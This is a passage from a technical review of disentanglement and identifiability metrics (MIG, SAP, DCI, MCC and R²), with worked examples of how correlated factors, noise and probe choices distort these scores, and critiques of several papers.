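Real observations alone cannot establish other assumptions, such as that the generator is invertible, that it is the same in every environment, or that two factors have no hidden common cause. With a simulator, the evaluator can guarantee by construction that these assumptions hold, which is one reason to begin with simulated data.

Without labels, one can still train the same model several times and compare the codes it learns. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues did this on image datasets with 20 random starting points, comparing the codes both directly and after allowing for linear mixing. If the codes differ by more than the theorem permits, either an assumption or the training has failed. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the runs may have the same error.

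### Matching the test to the guarantee

An evaluator who knows the equivalence class can choose a fair test. In the Gaussian example, the codes are (4z₁ − 5z₂)/3 and (5z₁ − 4z₂)/3. The best correlation between either factor and a single code is only 0.6 in absolute value, but a linear regression on both codes recovers both factors exactly. If the theorem guarantees recovery only up to linear mixing, the model has achieved everything the theorem guarantees, and the low correlation should not count against it. It would also be a mistake to report the perfect regression as evidence of disentanglement, because each code still mixes both factors.

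| What the theorem guarantees | Where it applies | A test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor, up to order and scale | Sparse shift autoencoders; linear mixing with a rectangular support | Correlation of each factor with its matching code (MCC) |
| An invertible function of each factor, up to order | iVAE when means and variances change; ICE-BeeM with a fixed dependence; Yamada and colleagues; G-CaRL | Rank correlation, or a nonlinear prediction of each factor from its one matching code |
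| Each factor, possibly mixed with its surrounding parents | Ng and colleagues | Change one factor at a time and check that each code responds only to its own factor and the permitted causes |
| Blocks of factors | Kim and colleagues; factors shared between views | Prediction of each block of factors from the matching block of codes, and no response to factors outside it |
| All factors, up to an invertible linear mixing | iVAE when the factors are Gaussian and only their means change; differences between activations without the sparsity requirement | Linear regression of each factor on all codes together (R²) |
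| Nothing about individual factors | A flexible model trained on single observations, with no further assumptions | Any test against known factors, repeated over many training runs and reported for those runs only |

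## Computing MIG, SAP and DCI on correlated factors

Joshi and colleagues point out that papers routinely report a score without checking whether it suits the data. The usual scores in disentanglement research are MIG, SAP and DCI. They date from 2017 and 2018, and researchers still report them together, as in *Decafs* (2026).

Each score starts from a table with one row per code and one column per factor, where each entry measures how informative the code is about the factor. MIG and SAP compare the entries within a column, and they are high if one code is much more informative about the factor than any other code. The disentanglement part of DCI compares the entries within a row, and it is high if a code is useful for only one factor. Correlation between factors changes the entries, because a code for height is also informative about foot length. It can therefore change all three scores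 even if the encoder stays the same.

### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed MIG as a score that needs no classifier. The mutual information I(ẑ; z) is the number of bits by which knowing the code ẑ reduces the uncertainty about the factor z. The uncertainty before seeing any code is the factor's entropy H(z), which is one bit for a balanced binary factor. With K factors,

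MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(ẑ₍₁₎; zₖ) − I(ẑ₍₂₎; zₖ)] / H(zₖ),

where ẑ₍₁₎ and ẑ₍₂₎ are the codes with the highest and second-highest mutual information with factor zₖ. The evaluator encodes a sample of observations, estimates the mutual information for every pair of code and factor, takes the gap in each column, divides it by the factor's entropy and averages the results.

Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best code's mutual information for two reasons. The gap shrinks if a rotation spreads a factor over several codes, and no other code needs to carry information about a factor that one code already represents reliably. MIG is therefore high when each factor sits in a single code, a property usually called completeness. Modularity instead requires each code to depend on a single factor. Suppose one code takes four values, one for each combination of two binary factors, and the other code is constant.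 This encoder has a perfect MIG although its only useful code mixes both factors.

The user still has to choose how to estimate the mutual information. A variational autoencoder assigns each observation a distribution of codes, and Chen and colleagues use the whole distribution. Locatello and colleagues use only its mean, because people normally use the mean as the representation. They sort each code's values from 10,000 observations into 20 bins. Binning makes unrelated codes look slightly informative, because random unevenness in the counts resembles a relationship. With 20 equally filled bins for both the code and the factor, this adds about 0.03 bits of spurious information for 10,000 observations and roughly 0.3 bits for 1,000, compared with the factor's entropy of 4.3 bits.

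### Separated attribute predictability

SAP applies the same idea to predictions. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, predict each factor from each code alone and record how well this works. If Sⱼₖ is the result for code j and factor k, then

SAP = (1/K) Σₖ [S₍₁₎ₖ − S₍₂₎ₖ],

where S₍₁₎ₖ and S₍₂₎ₖ are the two highest entries in column k. Like MIG, it is high when each factor sits in a single code.

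For a continuous factor, Sⱼₖ is the squared correlation between code and factor, which equals the share of variance explained by a linear regression. For a discrete factor, it is a classifier's accuracy. These two forms have different ranges. With an uninformative code, the squared correlation is 0, but accuracy on a balanced binary factor is still 0.5. A perfect encoder of independent, balanced binary factors therefore has a SAP of 1 in the squared-correlation form and 0.5 in the accuracy form.

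The classifier also varies. Locatello and colleagues use a linear support vector machine, while *Decafs* describes a decision tree. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses balanced accuracy, which weights rare and common values of a factor equally. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) describes SAP as comparing the best single code with a model that uses all codes. This is a different score, and a perfect encoder would show no gap on it.

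Because SAP uses linear regression, it can also give a good code a low score. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, give an example with two independent factors, uniform between −1 and 1, and two codes, each the fifteenth power of one factor. Each code depends on one factor and determines it exactly, yet SAP is 0.32.

Kumar and colleagues warned that a low SAP does not rule out good disentanglement, because two codes may represent the same factor. They suggested grouping codes that correlate with each other and computing the score for the groups. This does not work if the factors are correlated, because the grouping could merge two codes that the encoder had correctly separated.

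### DCI and its extension

Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI in 2018. It begins with a probe that predicts each factor from all codes together. The evaluator then reads off how much each code contributed to each prediction and arranges these importances in a table R, scaled so that every column sums to one. The disentanglement of code j is

Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ Pⱼₖ log_K Pⱼₖ, with Pⱼₖ = Rⱼₖ / Σₖ Rⱼₖ.

The sum is the negative entropy of the code's importances, scaled so that it is −1 when they are equal. Dⱼ is therefore 1 if the code matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D averages the Dⱼ, weighting each code by its total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, and informativeness is one minus the probe's prediction error. Disentanglement and completeness are easy to confuse, and *Structural Equation-VAE* describes them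 the other way round.

In DCI, the user chooses both the probe and the measure of importance. Eastwood and Williams used either Lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Locatello and colleagues used gradient boosted trees, which add up many small trees. The choice can change the score greatly. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) treated the raw pixels of robot-arm photographs as codes and got a disentanglement score of 0.84 with a random forest and 0.22 with a small neural network.

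Their paper also adds two scores to the original three. Explicitness, E, measures how easily a probe can extract a factor. The evaluator trains a series of probes of increasing capacity, for example decision trees of increasing depth, and plots the prediction error of each. Then

E = 1 − (area between the error curve and its lowest point) / [½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where κ₁ and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_b is the error of a trivial guess, and ℓ* is the lowest possible error. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows. The second addition, size, is the number of factors divided by the number of codes. It is useful because larger representations tend to be easier to read.

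A representation can score high on explicitness even when it mixes the factors. When Eastwood and colleagues mixed the true factors linearly, a neural network probe gave an explicitness of 1.0 and a disentanglement score of 0.13. Across 30 representations, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the performance of simple linear models on 14 further tasks, much more strongly than disentanglement did. Mueller and colleagues use the same five scores to evaluate features of language models.

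Eastwood and colleagues also connect the scores to identifiability. With a linear probe and as many codes as factors, if disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1, the encoder has recovered the factors up to order and sign (after standardising both codes and factors). With a nonlinear probe, the codes may also be invertible functions of the factors, and the result requires an importance measure that is zero exactly when the probe ignores a code. Neither result requires independent factors, so perfect DCI scores remain good evidence under correlation, but lower scores become hard to interpret.

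### Agreement on independent factors

Locatello and colleagues compared six scores on their 12,000 models, using datasets with independent factors. MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement ranked the models similarly, as did BetaVAE and FactorVAE, two scores that test whether a classifier can tell from the codes which factor was held fixed. The sixth score, Modularity, ranked them differently. It uses mutual information to test whether each code depends on at most one factor. Among the other five scores, rank correlations were strong on the dSprites dataset of simple shapes and two of its variants, and mild on the other four datasets. MIG and DCI disentanglement were one of the most closely correlated pairs.

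Two scores with a strong rank correlation can still lead to different decisions. Locatello and colleagues used one score to choose training settings, then compared a model trained with those settings to a randomly chosen one. The selected model did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when judged by the same score on the same dataset, and in 62.6% when judged by a different score.

Similar rankings also do not imply similar values. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of a baseline model on Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered objects. The models averaged 0.83 on DCI and 0.22 on MIG. A different weighting of the training loss raised these averages to 0.93 and 0.40. Both metrics therefore rank the reweighted version higher, but a reader who saw only the DCI scores would think the models were much better than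 a reader who saw only the MIG scores.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the difference between rows and columns. An encoder that stores one factor in two codes can satisfy the row property and fail the column property. They also tested whether each score is high for all representations with the property it is meant to measure, and low for all others. Only MIG passed both tests. But their proof that MIG is high for good representations assumes that once one code captures a factor, the other codes carry almost no information about it. This assumption is reasonable when the factors are independent, but it is false when they are correlated.

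### A perfect encoder on correlated factors

The two binary factors from the earlier example, A and B, agree in 90% of cases, and the encoder copies A into code 1 and B into code 2. Code 1 provides the full bit of information about A. Code 2 gives the value of A correctly nine times in ten, so the uncertainty that remains is

H(A | B) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits,

and code 2 provides the other 0.531 bits. The gap is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469. The result for B is the same, so MIG is 0.469. If A and B were independent, code 2 would provide no information about A and MIG would be 1.

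In general, a perfect encoder scores H(A | B)/H(A) on factor A, where B is the other factor that shares the most information with A. Encoders that represent both factors in separate codes can't score higher, but some other encoders can, as a later example shows. The effect on the average score depends on how many factors are correlated. If only two of six factors were correlated as strongly as A and B, a perfect encoder would average 0.82. If the six factors formed three such pairs, it would average 0.47.

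SAP falls for the same reason. Code 1 predicts A with 100% accuracy and code 2 with 90%, so the accuracy-based score falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With squared correlation, code 1 scores 1 and code 2 scores 0.8² = 0.64, so SAP falls from 1 to 0.36.

How much correlation lowers MIG also depends on the factors' distributions and on how they are binned. The binary factors, with a correlation of 0.8, gave a MIG of 0.469. For two normally distributed factors with the same correlation, a perfect encoder gets 0.73 if the evaluator splits every variable at its median, and at least 0.82 with 20 equally filled bins. The score is higher with 20 bins because the code for one factor provides at most 0.74 bits about the other, however fine the bins, while the entropy in the denominator grows with the number of bins.

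In simulations with 1,000 samples and at least five normally distributed factors, Joshi and colleagues found that the MIG of a perfect encoder was only about 0.8 when the factors were independent and fell to about 0.2 as the correlation rose to 0.99.

DCI disentanglement can avoid this problem because its probe takes all codes as input at once. A decision tree that predicts A makes no errors after splitting on code 1, so it does not use code 2. Code 1 therefore gets all the importance for A, code 2 gets all the importance for B, and D is 1. Lasso gives the same result.

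When factors are correlated, a random forest may assign importance to the wrong code. Many forests consider only a random subset of the codes at each split so that their trees differ. With two codes and one candidate per split, half of the trees that predict A have to start with code 2. Code 2 gets 64% of the importance in those trees because it removes most of the uncertainty about A, and code 1 gets 36%. Averaged over the forest, code 2 gets 32%, and D falls to 0.10. If the factors were independent, splitting on code 2 would not reduce the uncertainty about A, so D would still be 1. Evaluators should therefore let trees consider every code at each split when factors are correlated.

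### Adding a little noise

Trained encoders are rarely exact. Suppose each code is flipped at random in 5% of cases, independently of the factors and of the other code. Code 1 still depends only on A and code 2 only on B. But code 2 is now useful for predicting A, because it helps detect errors in code 1.

A decision tree usually measures the uncertainty in a group of cases by its Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in which A = 1. It is 0.5 before any split. Code 1 is correct 95% of the time, so splitting on it reduces the impurity to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, a gain of 0.405. Code 2 matches A in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of cases, so it would gain less, and the tree splits on code 1 first. It then splits each group on code 2:

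| Codes | Share of cases | Code 1 is correct | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 82.4% | 99.2% | 0.017 |
| Disagree | 17.6% | 75.6% | 0.369 |

The average impurity is now 0.824 × 0.017 + 0.176 × 0.369 = 0.079, so the second split gains another 0.016. Code 2 gets 0.016/(0.405 + 0.016), or 3.8%, of the importance for A. By symmetry, code 1 gets 3.8% of the importance for B. Each row of the table therefore contains 96.2% and 3.8%, and

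D = 1 + 0.962 log₂ 0.962 + 0.038 log₂ 0.038 = 0.77.

A share of less than 4% lowers D by 0.23 because entropy rises steeply near zero. With independent factors, code 2 would contain no information about A, so the second split would gain nothing and D would stay at 1. Consistent with this, Eastwood and colleagues obtained disentanglement scores between 0.93 and 0.97 with all three of their probes, even after adding a little noise to the true factors of a dataset with independent factors.

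The tree is not making a mistake. A probe is supposed to predict as well as it can, and the other code improves the prediction, just as a second noisy measurement helped the regression in the example from Funke and colleagues. The problem lies in reading the probe's use of a code as evidence of what the code depends on. The size of the error also depends heavily on how the evaluator measures importance:

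| Measure of importance | Share for the wrong code | D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the code is left out | 0% | 1 |
| Decision tree with Gini impurity | 3.8% | 0.77 |
| Decision tree with entropy | 10.9% | 0.50 |
| Absolute weights of a linear regression | 24.0% | 0.21 |

All four rows use the same codes and data, and all four scores would be 1 if A and B were independent. The accuracy measure gives code 2 no importance because code 1 remains the better guess when the codes disagree. However, this measure can also miss real mixing that is too weak to change the most likely answer, so it is not always the best choice.

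Correlation affects explicitness much less here. With squared error as the loss, a tree of depth one has an error of 0.0475 and a tree of depth two has an error of 0.0394, compared with 0.25 for a trivial guess. The formula gives E = 1 − 0.0040/0.125 = 0.97, compared with 1 for independent factors.

### When one factor determines another

Functional dependence can lower DCI disentanglement even without noise. Joshi and colleagues consider a perfect encoder of several factors, where z₁ follows a normal distribution and z₂ = z₁³. Either of the first two codes is then enough to predict both z₁ and z₂. A decision tree gains equally from splitting on either code, so it may use both, and the importance of each code spreads over two factors.

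If the tree divides the importance evenly, D is 0 when these are the only two factors. Adding three independent factors raises it to 0.83, and adding eighteen raises it to 0.98. Joshi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiments, where the score dipped noticeably with five factors and less with twenty, and more data did not remove the dip.

A linear probe can give the same encoder a perfect score. Code 1 already fits z₁ exactly, and any linear combination that includes z₁³ fits worse, so the regression gives code 2 a weight of zero. Joshi and colleagues incorrectly attribute the score to z₁ and z₁³ being uncorrelated when z₁ is normally distributed, but their correlation is 0.77.

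The linear probe has this advantage only if the dependence is nonlinear. In the circuit example, resistance is a linear function of temperature, so a linear regression can predict temperature from either code or any suitable combination of the two. The weights are therefore arbitrary, and a different probe would not help.

### Ranking encoders and comparing datasets

A low maximum score would matter less if the scores still ranked encoders correctly. The table shows the scores for the copying encoder, with and without noise, and for an encoder that copies A into code 1 and leaves code 2 constant. DCI uses a single decision tree with Gini impurity.

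| Encoder | Factors | MIG | SAP (accuracy) | SAP (squared correlation) | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A and B | Independent | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies A and B, 5% flips | Independent | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Copies A and B | Correlated | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Copies A and B, 5% flips | Correlated | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Copies A, ignores B | Correlated | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0 |

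On the correlated data, MIG and SAP correctly rank the exact copy above the noisy one, but they rank the encoder that ignores B above both. In that encoder, code 1 predicts B well and no other code does, so the gap for B is large. The mixed encoder from the first section, which records A and whether A and B agree, also gets a MIG of 0.77. On correlated data, then, MIG and SAP can reliably rank only encoders already known to keep every factor in its own code, and an evaluator who knows that has little need for the score.

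DCI disentanglement (D) is more useful for ranking encoders. With a suitable probe and no functional dependence between factors, a perfect encoder gets 1, so nothing can rank above it. Scores below 1 combine the effects of mixing and noise, so a precise encoder that mixes the factors slightly could rank above a noisy one that keeps them fully separate. The ranking is therefore most credible when both encoders are about equally informative and the evaluator uses the same probe, importance measure and sample for both. Even then, D cannot show that a representation is complete or useful. The encoder that ignores B gets 0, although its one informative code depends only on A and its actual fault is losing a factor.

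Comparisons between datasets with different correlations are more misleading. The noisy encoder gets a MIG of 0.71 on independent factors, while the exact encoder gets 0.47 on correlated ones. The difference comes entirely from the data, but someone comparing the scores would conclude that the exact encoder separates the factors less well. DCI has the same problem when the encoder is noisy, since the same encoder gets 1 on one dataset and 0.77 on the other.

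*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports DCI scores for models trained on versions of Shapes3D with different numbers of correlated factor pairs. The score was 0.84 with no correlated pairs, and 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80 with one, two and three pairs. The paper concludes that its method copes well with correlation. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. But even a clear drop would be ambiguous if each model had been scored on data with the same correlations as its training data, because fitting the probe on correlated data can lower the score even when the encoder is unchanged.

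Dividing MIG by its ceiling would give the exact copy a score of 1 on both datasets, and dependency-aware MIG starts from this idea. However, division alone would give the encoder that ignores B a score of 0.766/0.469 = 1.63, so a correction must also account for which factors the codes represent.

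## Using MCC and R², and testing every score on known encoders

MIG and SAP can give a perfect encoder a low score when factors are correlated. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R² do not, because an encoder that copies every factor scores 1 on both at any correlation. Their usual error is to give high scores to encoders that mix or lose factors.

These errors matter because researchers who study identifiability rely on the two scores. Joshi and colleagues, in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA at major machine learning conferences from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC to test whether a model recovers individual factors and R² to test whether it recovers a group of factors as a whole.

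### The mean correlation coefficient

MCC starts from a table C of correlations, with one row per factor and one column per code. An assignment algorithm then pairs each factor with a different code so that the absolute correlations of the pairs are as large as possible in total. The score is their average. For d factors and d codes, *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) writes this as

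MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σⱼ |Cⱼ,π(j)|,

where π(j) is the code paired with factor j.

The pairing must be one-to-one so that a single code can't count for several correlated factors. In the example of two binary factors that agree nine times in ten, suppose an encoder copies A into code 1 and fills code 2 with noise. Code 1 has a correlation of 1 with A and 0.8 with B, but MCC can pair it with only one factor, so the score is 0.5. The encoder that records A and whether A and B agree also gets 0.5, since agreement is uncorrelated with B. The encoder that copies both factors gets 1. MCC ranks these three encoders correctly, whereas MIG ranked the copying encoder last.

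The usual version of MCC uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Shifting or rescaling individual codes therefore leaves the score unchanged, but other transformations can change it. Khemakhem and colleagues' ICE-BeeM paper describes the score as unaffected by transformations of individual codes, and its example has codes equal to the squares of the factors. But if the factors are symmetric around zero, each square has zero correlation with its factor. Even an invertible function can lower the score. For example, the cube of a normally distributed factor has a correlation of only 0.77 with that factor.

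*Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) instead uses the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. A continuous invertible function of one factor either preserves or reverses the order of its values, so the Spearman version is 1 for the cube.

### How correlation changes MCC

Take two factors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and an encoder whose codes are

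ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂, ẑ₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂.

The covariance of z₁ and ẑ₁ is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of ẑ₁ is 1 + 0.25 + ρ. Their correlation is therefore

r = (1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ).

The other pair has the same correlation by symmetry, so this is also the MCC. It is 0.894 for independent factors, 0.945 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.989 at ρ = 0.9, even though the encoder is the same. Using ranks does not prevent this increase. With the Spearman correlation and normally distributed factors, the score rises from 0.886 to 0.988 over the same range of ρ.

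The reason is easier to see from the share of ẑ₁ that z₁ cannot explain:

1 − r² = 0.25(1 − ρ²)/(1.25 + ρ).

The code contains half of z₂, but a linear regression on z₁ explains a share ρ² of z₂'s variance. At ρ = 0.9, only the remaining 19% can be used to detect the mixing.

An encoder that mixes factors can therefore score higher than one that separates them but adds a little noise. If each code is a different factor plus independent noise, and has a correlation of 0.95 with that factor, MCC is 0.95 at every ρ. The mixed encoder exceeds this score only when ρ is above about 0.55.

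Joshi and colleagues derive the same formula for a general amount of mixing, with ε in place of 0.5. They state as a proposition that the MCC of a linearly mixed encoder approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1. This holds for the symmetric mixing they analyse, but not for every mixed encoder. If the codes are the sum and the difference of the two factors, then as ρ approaches 1, the sum becomes almost perfectly correlated with both factors and the difference almost uncorrelated with either, so MCC approaches 0.5.

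Correlation can also lower the MCC of a mixed encoder, even when the correlation is far from extreme. The codes (4z₁ − 5z₂)/3 and (5z₁ − 4z₂)/3 from the section on identifiability have an MCC of 0.78 on independent factors and 0.60 at ρ = 0.8. Positive correlation hides mixing that adds factors together, but it makes mixing that subtracts one factor from another more visible until the correlation is very strong. An evaluator who sees a high MCC on positively correlated factors should therefore first suspect additive mixing, such as merging height and foot length into a general "size".

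### What R² measures

For R², the evaluator fits a regression that predicts one factor from all the codes together, and records the share of the factor's variance that the regression explains:

R²ⱼ = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors for zⱼ)/(variance of zⱼ).

The score is the average over factors, ideally on observations that were not used to fit the regression. Most researchers use a linear regression.

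Correlation does not matter for an invertible linear mixing because the regression can undo it exactly. For the two codes above,

z₁ = (4ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂)/3,

and this equation holds for every observation, however often each combination of factors occurs. R² is therefore 1 at any ρ. The same argument applies to every invertible linear mixing, so R² gives no information about whether the factors are separate. The linearly mixed factors that Eastwood and colleagues tested are an extreme case, with an informativeness of 1.0 despite their very low disentanglement score.

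The same thing happens with trained encoders. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) trained encoders on 3D Shapes images, with labels that each depended on only a few factors, and varied the correlation between factors. Except under very strong regularisation, every method recovered the factors up to a linear mixing, but their MCC scores differed. A method that used few codes for each label kept a high MCC under strong correlation, while one that ran linear ICA on the learned codes did much worse. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because standard ICA produces uncorrelated codes. When two factors correlate at ρ, uncorrelated codes can have an MCC of at most (√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ))/2, which is 0.85 at ρ = 0.9.

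R² does change with correlation if the encoder loses information. The table uses a linear regression and a large sample to compare five encoders of two factors.

| Codes | MCC, ρ = 0 | MCC, ρ = 0.8 | R², ρ = 0 | R², ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂ | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂, twice | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
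| z₁ and noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The encoder that outputs the sum twice merges the two factors, so no decoder can recover them. It still gets an MCC of 0.95 and an R² of 0.90 when the factors are correlated. The Nigerian children's height and foot length correlate at 0.652, and an encoder that returned only the sum of the two standardised measurements would get an MCC of 0.91 and an R² of 0.83.

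The two scores are also on different scales. The paper on sparse shift autoencoders by Joshi and colleagues gives MCC ≤ R ≤ R², but R ≤ R² is backwards, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. If each code correlates with its factor at 0.9 and the other codes do not help predict it, MCC is 0.9 and R² is 0.81. R² can therefore be lower than MCC without anything being wrong.

### Encoders with a known answer

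A trained encoder is a poor test of a score because nobody knows what value the score should take. Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore constructed encoders instead of training them. They drew factor values from a chosen distribution and computed the codes directly from those values. Since no training took place, any incorrect result comes from the score itself or from its estimation.

| Encoder | Example of its codes | Correct verdict |
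|---|---|---|
| Rescaled copies | 2z₁, −z₂ | Separate |
| Nonlinear copies | tanh z₁, z₂³ | Separate |
| Linear mixture | z₁ + 0.5z₂, 0.5z₁ + z₂ | Mixed |
| Dropped factors | z₁ only | Separate but possibly incomplete |
| Duplicates | 1.3z₁, 0.9z₁, −0.7z₂ | Separate |
| Nonlinear copies with extra codes | tanh z₁, z₂³, z₁z₂ | Mixed in the extra codes |
| Linear mixture with extra codes | Four different sums of z₁ and z₂ | Mixed |
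| Spread codes | sin z₁, cos z₁, sin z₂, cos z₂ | Separate |
| Random numbers | Noise | No information |

Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Scores that need a probe used 80% of the samples for training and 20% for testing. The wider sweeps covered 50 to 10,000 samples, 2 to 20 factors and up to 200 codes.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues had tested scores on constructed encoders in 2019. One of theirs had the codes z₁, z₁²⁵ + z₂²⁵ and z₂, and a SAP of 0.98 despite its mixed second code. Joshi and colleagues go further by varying the factors as well as the encoder, and by stating four properties a score should have:

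- It should not change with the correlation between factors if the encoder stays the same.
- It should be 1 if the encoder recovers every factor that can vary freely, and less than 1 if it misses one.
- It should not change if an encoder represents the same factors equally well with more codes.
- It should be close to 0 for codes that carry no information.

### Results for correlated factors

With rescaled copies of the factors, MCC and R² stayed near 1 whether the factors were independent, correlated or functionally dependent. With a linear mixture, MCC rose with the correlation between factors and reached 0.97. The rise was steeper with more factors, and a simple sum shows why. If ten factors all correlate with each other at ρ, their sum correlates with each of them at √((1 + 9ρ)/10), which rises from 0.32 at ρ = 0 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9. For two factors, it rises only from 0.71 to 0.97.

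DCI disentanglement had the opposite problem. It was close to zero for almost any linear mixture, so a reader could not use it to distinguish an encoder that preserved all the information from one that preserved none.

To vary the amount of mixing, Joshi and colleagues used the condition number of the mixing matrix, κ, which is the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch. In their construction, κ = 1 gives a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, although they write that it gives back the rescaled copies. A 45-degree rotation of two factors mixes them equally, even though its κ is 1. An encoder that returns z₁ and z₂/50 has a κ of 50 but does not mix the factors. The experiments therefore vary how unevenly the matrix stretches the factors, and κ does not measure how much it mixes them.

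Their summary also lists R² as fully satisfying the first property, but it doesn't. They define the property as one that must hold for every encoder, and R² rises with correlation whenever an encoder has lost or blurred a factor. Their own experiments with dropped factors show this, as does the example from Funke and colleagues, in which a noisy measurement of one factor helps to estimate the other.

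### Results for dropped factors

To test the second property, Joshi and colleagues began with ten factors and removed them from the encoder one at a time. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one factor was left, because their implementation averages over only the matched pairs. Counting each unmatched factor as zero would give 0.1 in that case. An evaluator should check how a program treats unmatched factors before using MCC on an encoder with fewer codes than factors.

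R² fell in proportion to the number of independent factors removed. When the removed factor was z₁³ and the encoder kept z₁, R² correctly stayed near 1, because no information was lost. When two other factors jointly determined the removed one, R² fell as much as if the removed factor had been independent.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current score detects a dependence on several factors. This seems to be a limitation of the regression they used rather than R² itself. They describe the regression as linear in one place and nonlinear in another, but the results look like those of a linear one. If z₁ is normally distributed, a linear regression on z₁ explains 60% of the variance of z₁³, which gives an average of 0.96 over ten factors. A linear regression explains none of the variance of the product of two independent factors with mean zero, which gives an average of 0.90, the same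 as for an independent factor. A regression that includes products of codes as inputs would recover the product exactly.

The paper is inconsistent about DCI disentanglement. In a summary figure and a formal proposition, the score stays at 1 when independent factors are dropped, but in the description of the experiment it declines steadily. Both results are possible, depending on how a program treats the importances for a factor it cannot predict. If they stay near zero, as the proposition assumes, the dropped factor has no weight in the average and the score stays at 1. But many programs rescale the importances for each factor to sum to one, so the dropped factor's meaningless traces of importance count as much in total as the importances for any other factor. If those traces are spread evenly over the codes, an encoder that keeps nine of ten factors scores 0.86, one that keeps five scores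 0.35, and one that keeps a single factor scores 0. This rescaling probably explains the decline in the experiment, and it means that two correct implementations of DCI can give the same encoder scores of 1 and 0.

### Results for extra codes

Encoders often have more codes than there are factors, especially when researchers study the activations of a language model. With twice as many codes as factors, the scores still told separate encoders from mixed ones. At higher ratios they began to fail in different ways:

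- MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 for spread codes as the number of codes grew from two to ten per factor. It pairs a factor with only one code, and each code contained less and less of the factor.
- DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 for a linear mixture as the ratio grew from 1.5 to 10, although every code still mixed the factors.
- R² collapsed for nonlinear copies with extra mixed codes.

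Only duplicates left all the scores unchanged. The result for R² is surprising because adding codes cannot reduce the variance that the best possible regression explains. The collapse probably comes from fitting the regression to a limited sample, where products of factors can produce extreme values. The paper's first figure lists R² as robust to extra codes, but its summary table marks it as failing, which is consistent with the experiment.

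### Random codes and sample size

The last property concerns chance. In a finite sample, even random codes correlate slightly with the factors, and MCC picks the largest of these accidental correlations. With n samples, each has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations is roughly

√(2 ln m / n),

so when there are many more codes than factors, this is approximately the MCC of a random encoder. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio of codes to samples, m/n, determines the inflation and that MCC is unreliable once it exceeds 0.1. Their formula does not support that rule:

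| Codes (m) | Samples (n) | m/n | √(2 ln m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.06 |

The chance level depends far more on the number of samples than on the number of codes, which enters the formula only through its logarithm. An encoder with 4,096 codes and 4,096 samples fails the rule for using MCC, although chance contributes only about 0.06. With ten codes and 100 samples, the encoder just meets the rule, but chance contributes 0.21. The paper lists the formula's values for different ratios, and they all fit m = 10. With m fixed, the ratio changes only when n does, which may be why the ratio seemed to be what mattered. By the formula, keeping the chance level near 0.1 takes about 460 samples for ten codes and 1,660 for 4,096.

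The paper also reports much higher scores for random codes than the formula predicts, such as 0.83 at a ratio of 0.5 with as many codes as factors. It attributes the difference to the formula being too low for small samples. But with ten codes and 20 samples, which is the same ratio, the largest of ten random correlations averages about 0.42, and a one-to-one matching cannot average more than that. The 0.83 must therefore have another cause, perhaps a score computed on only part of the sample. Computing the baseline for one's own data is safer than taking it from the paper's table.

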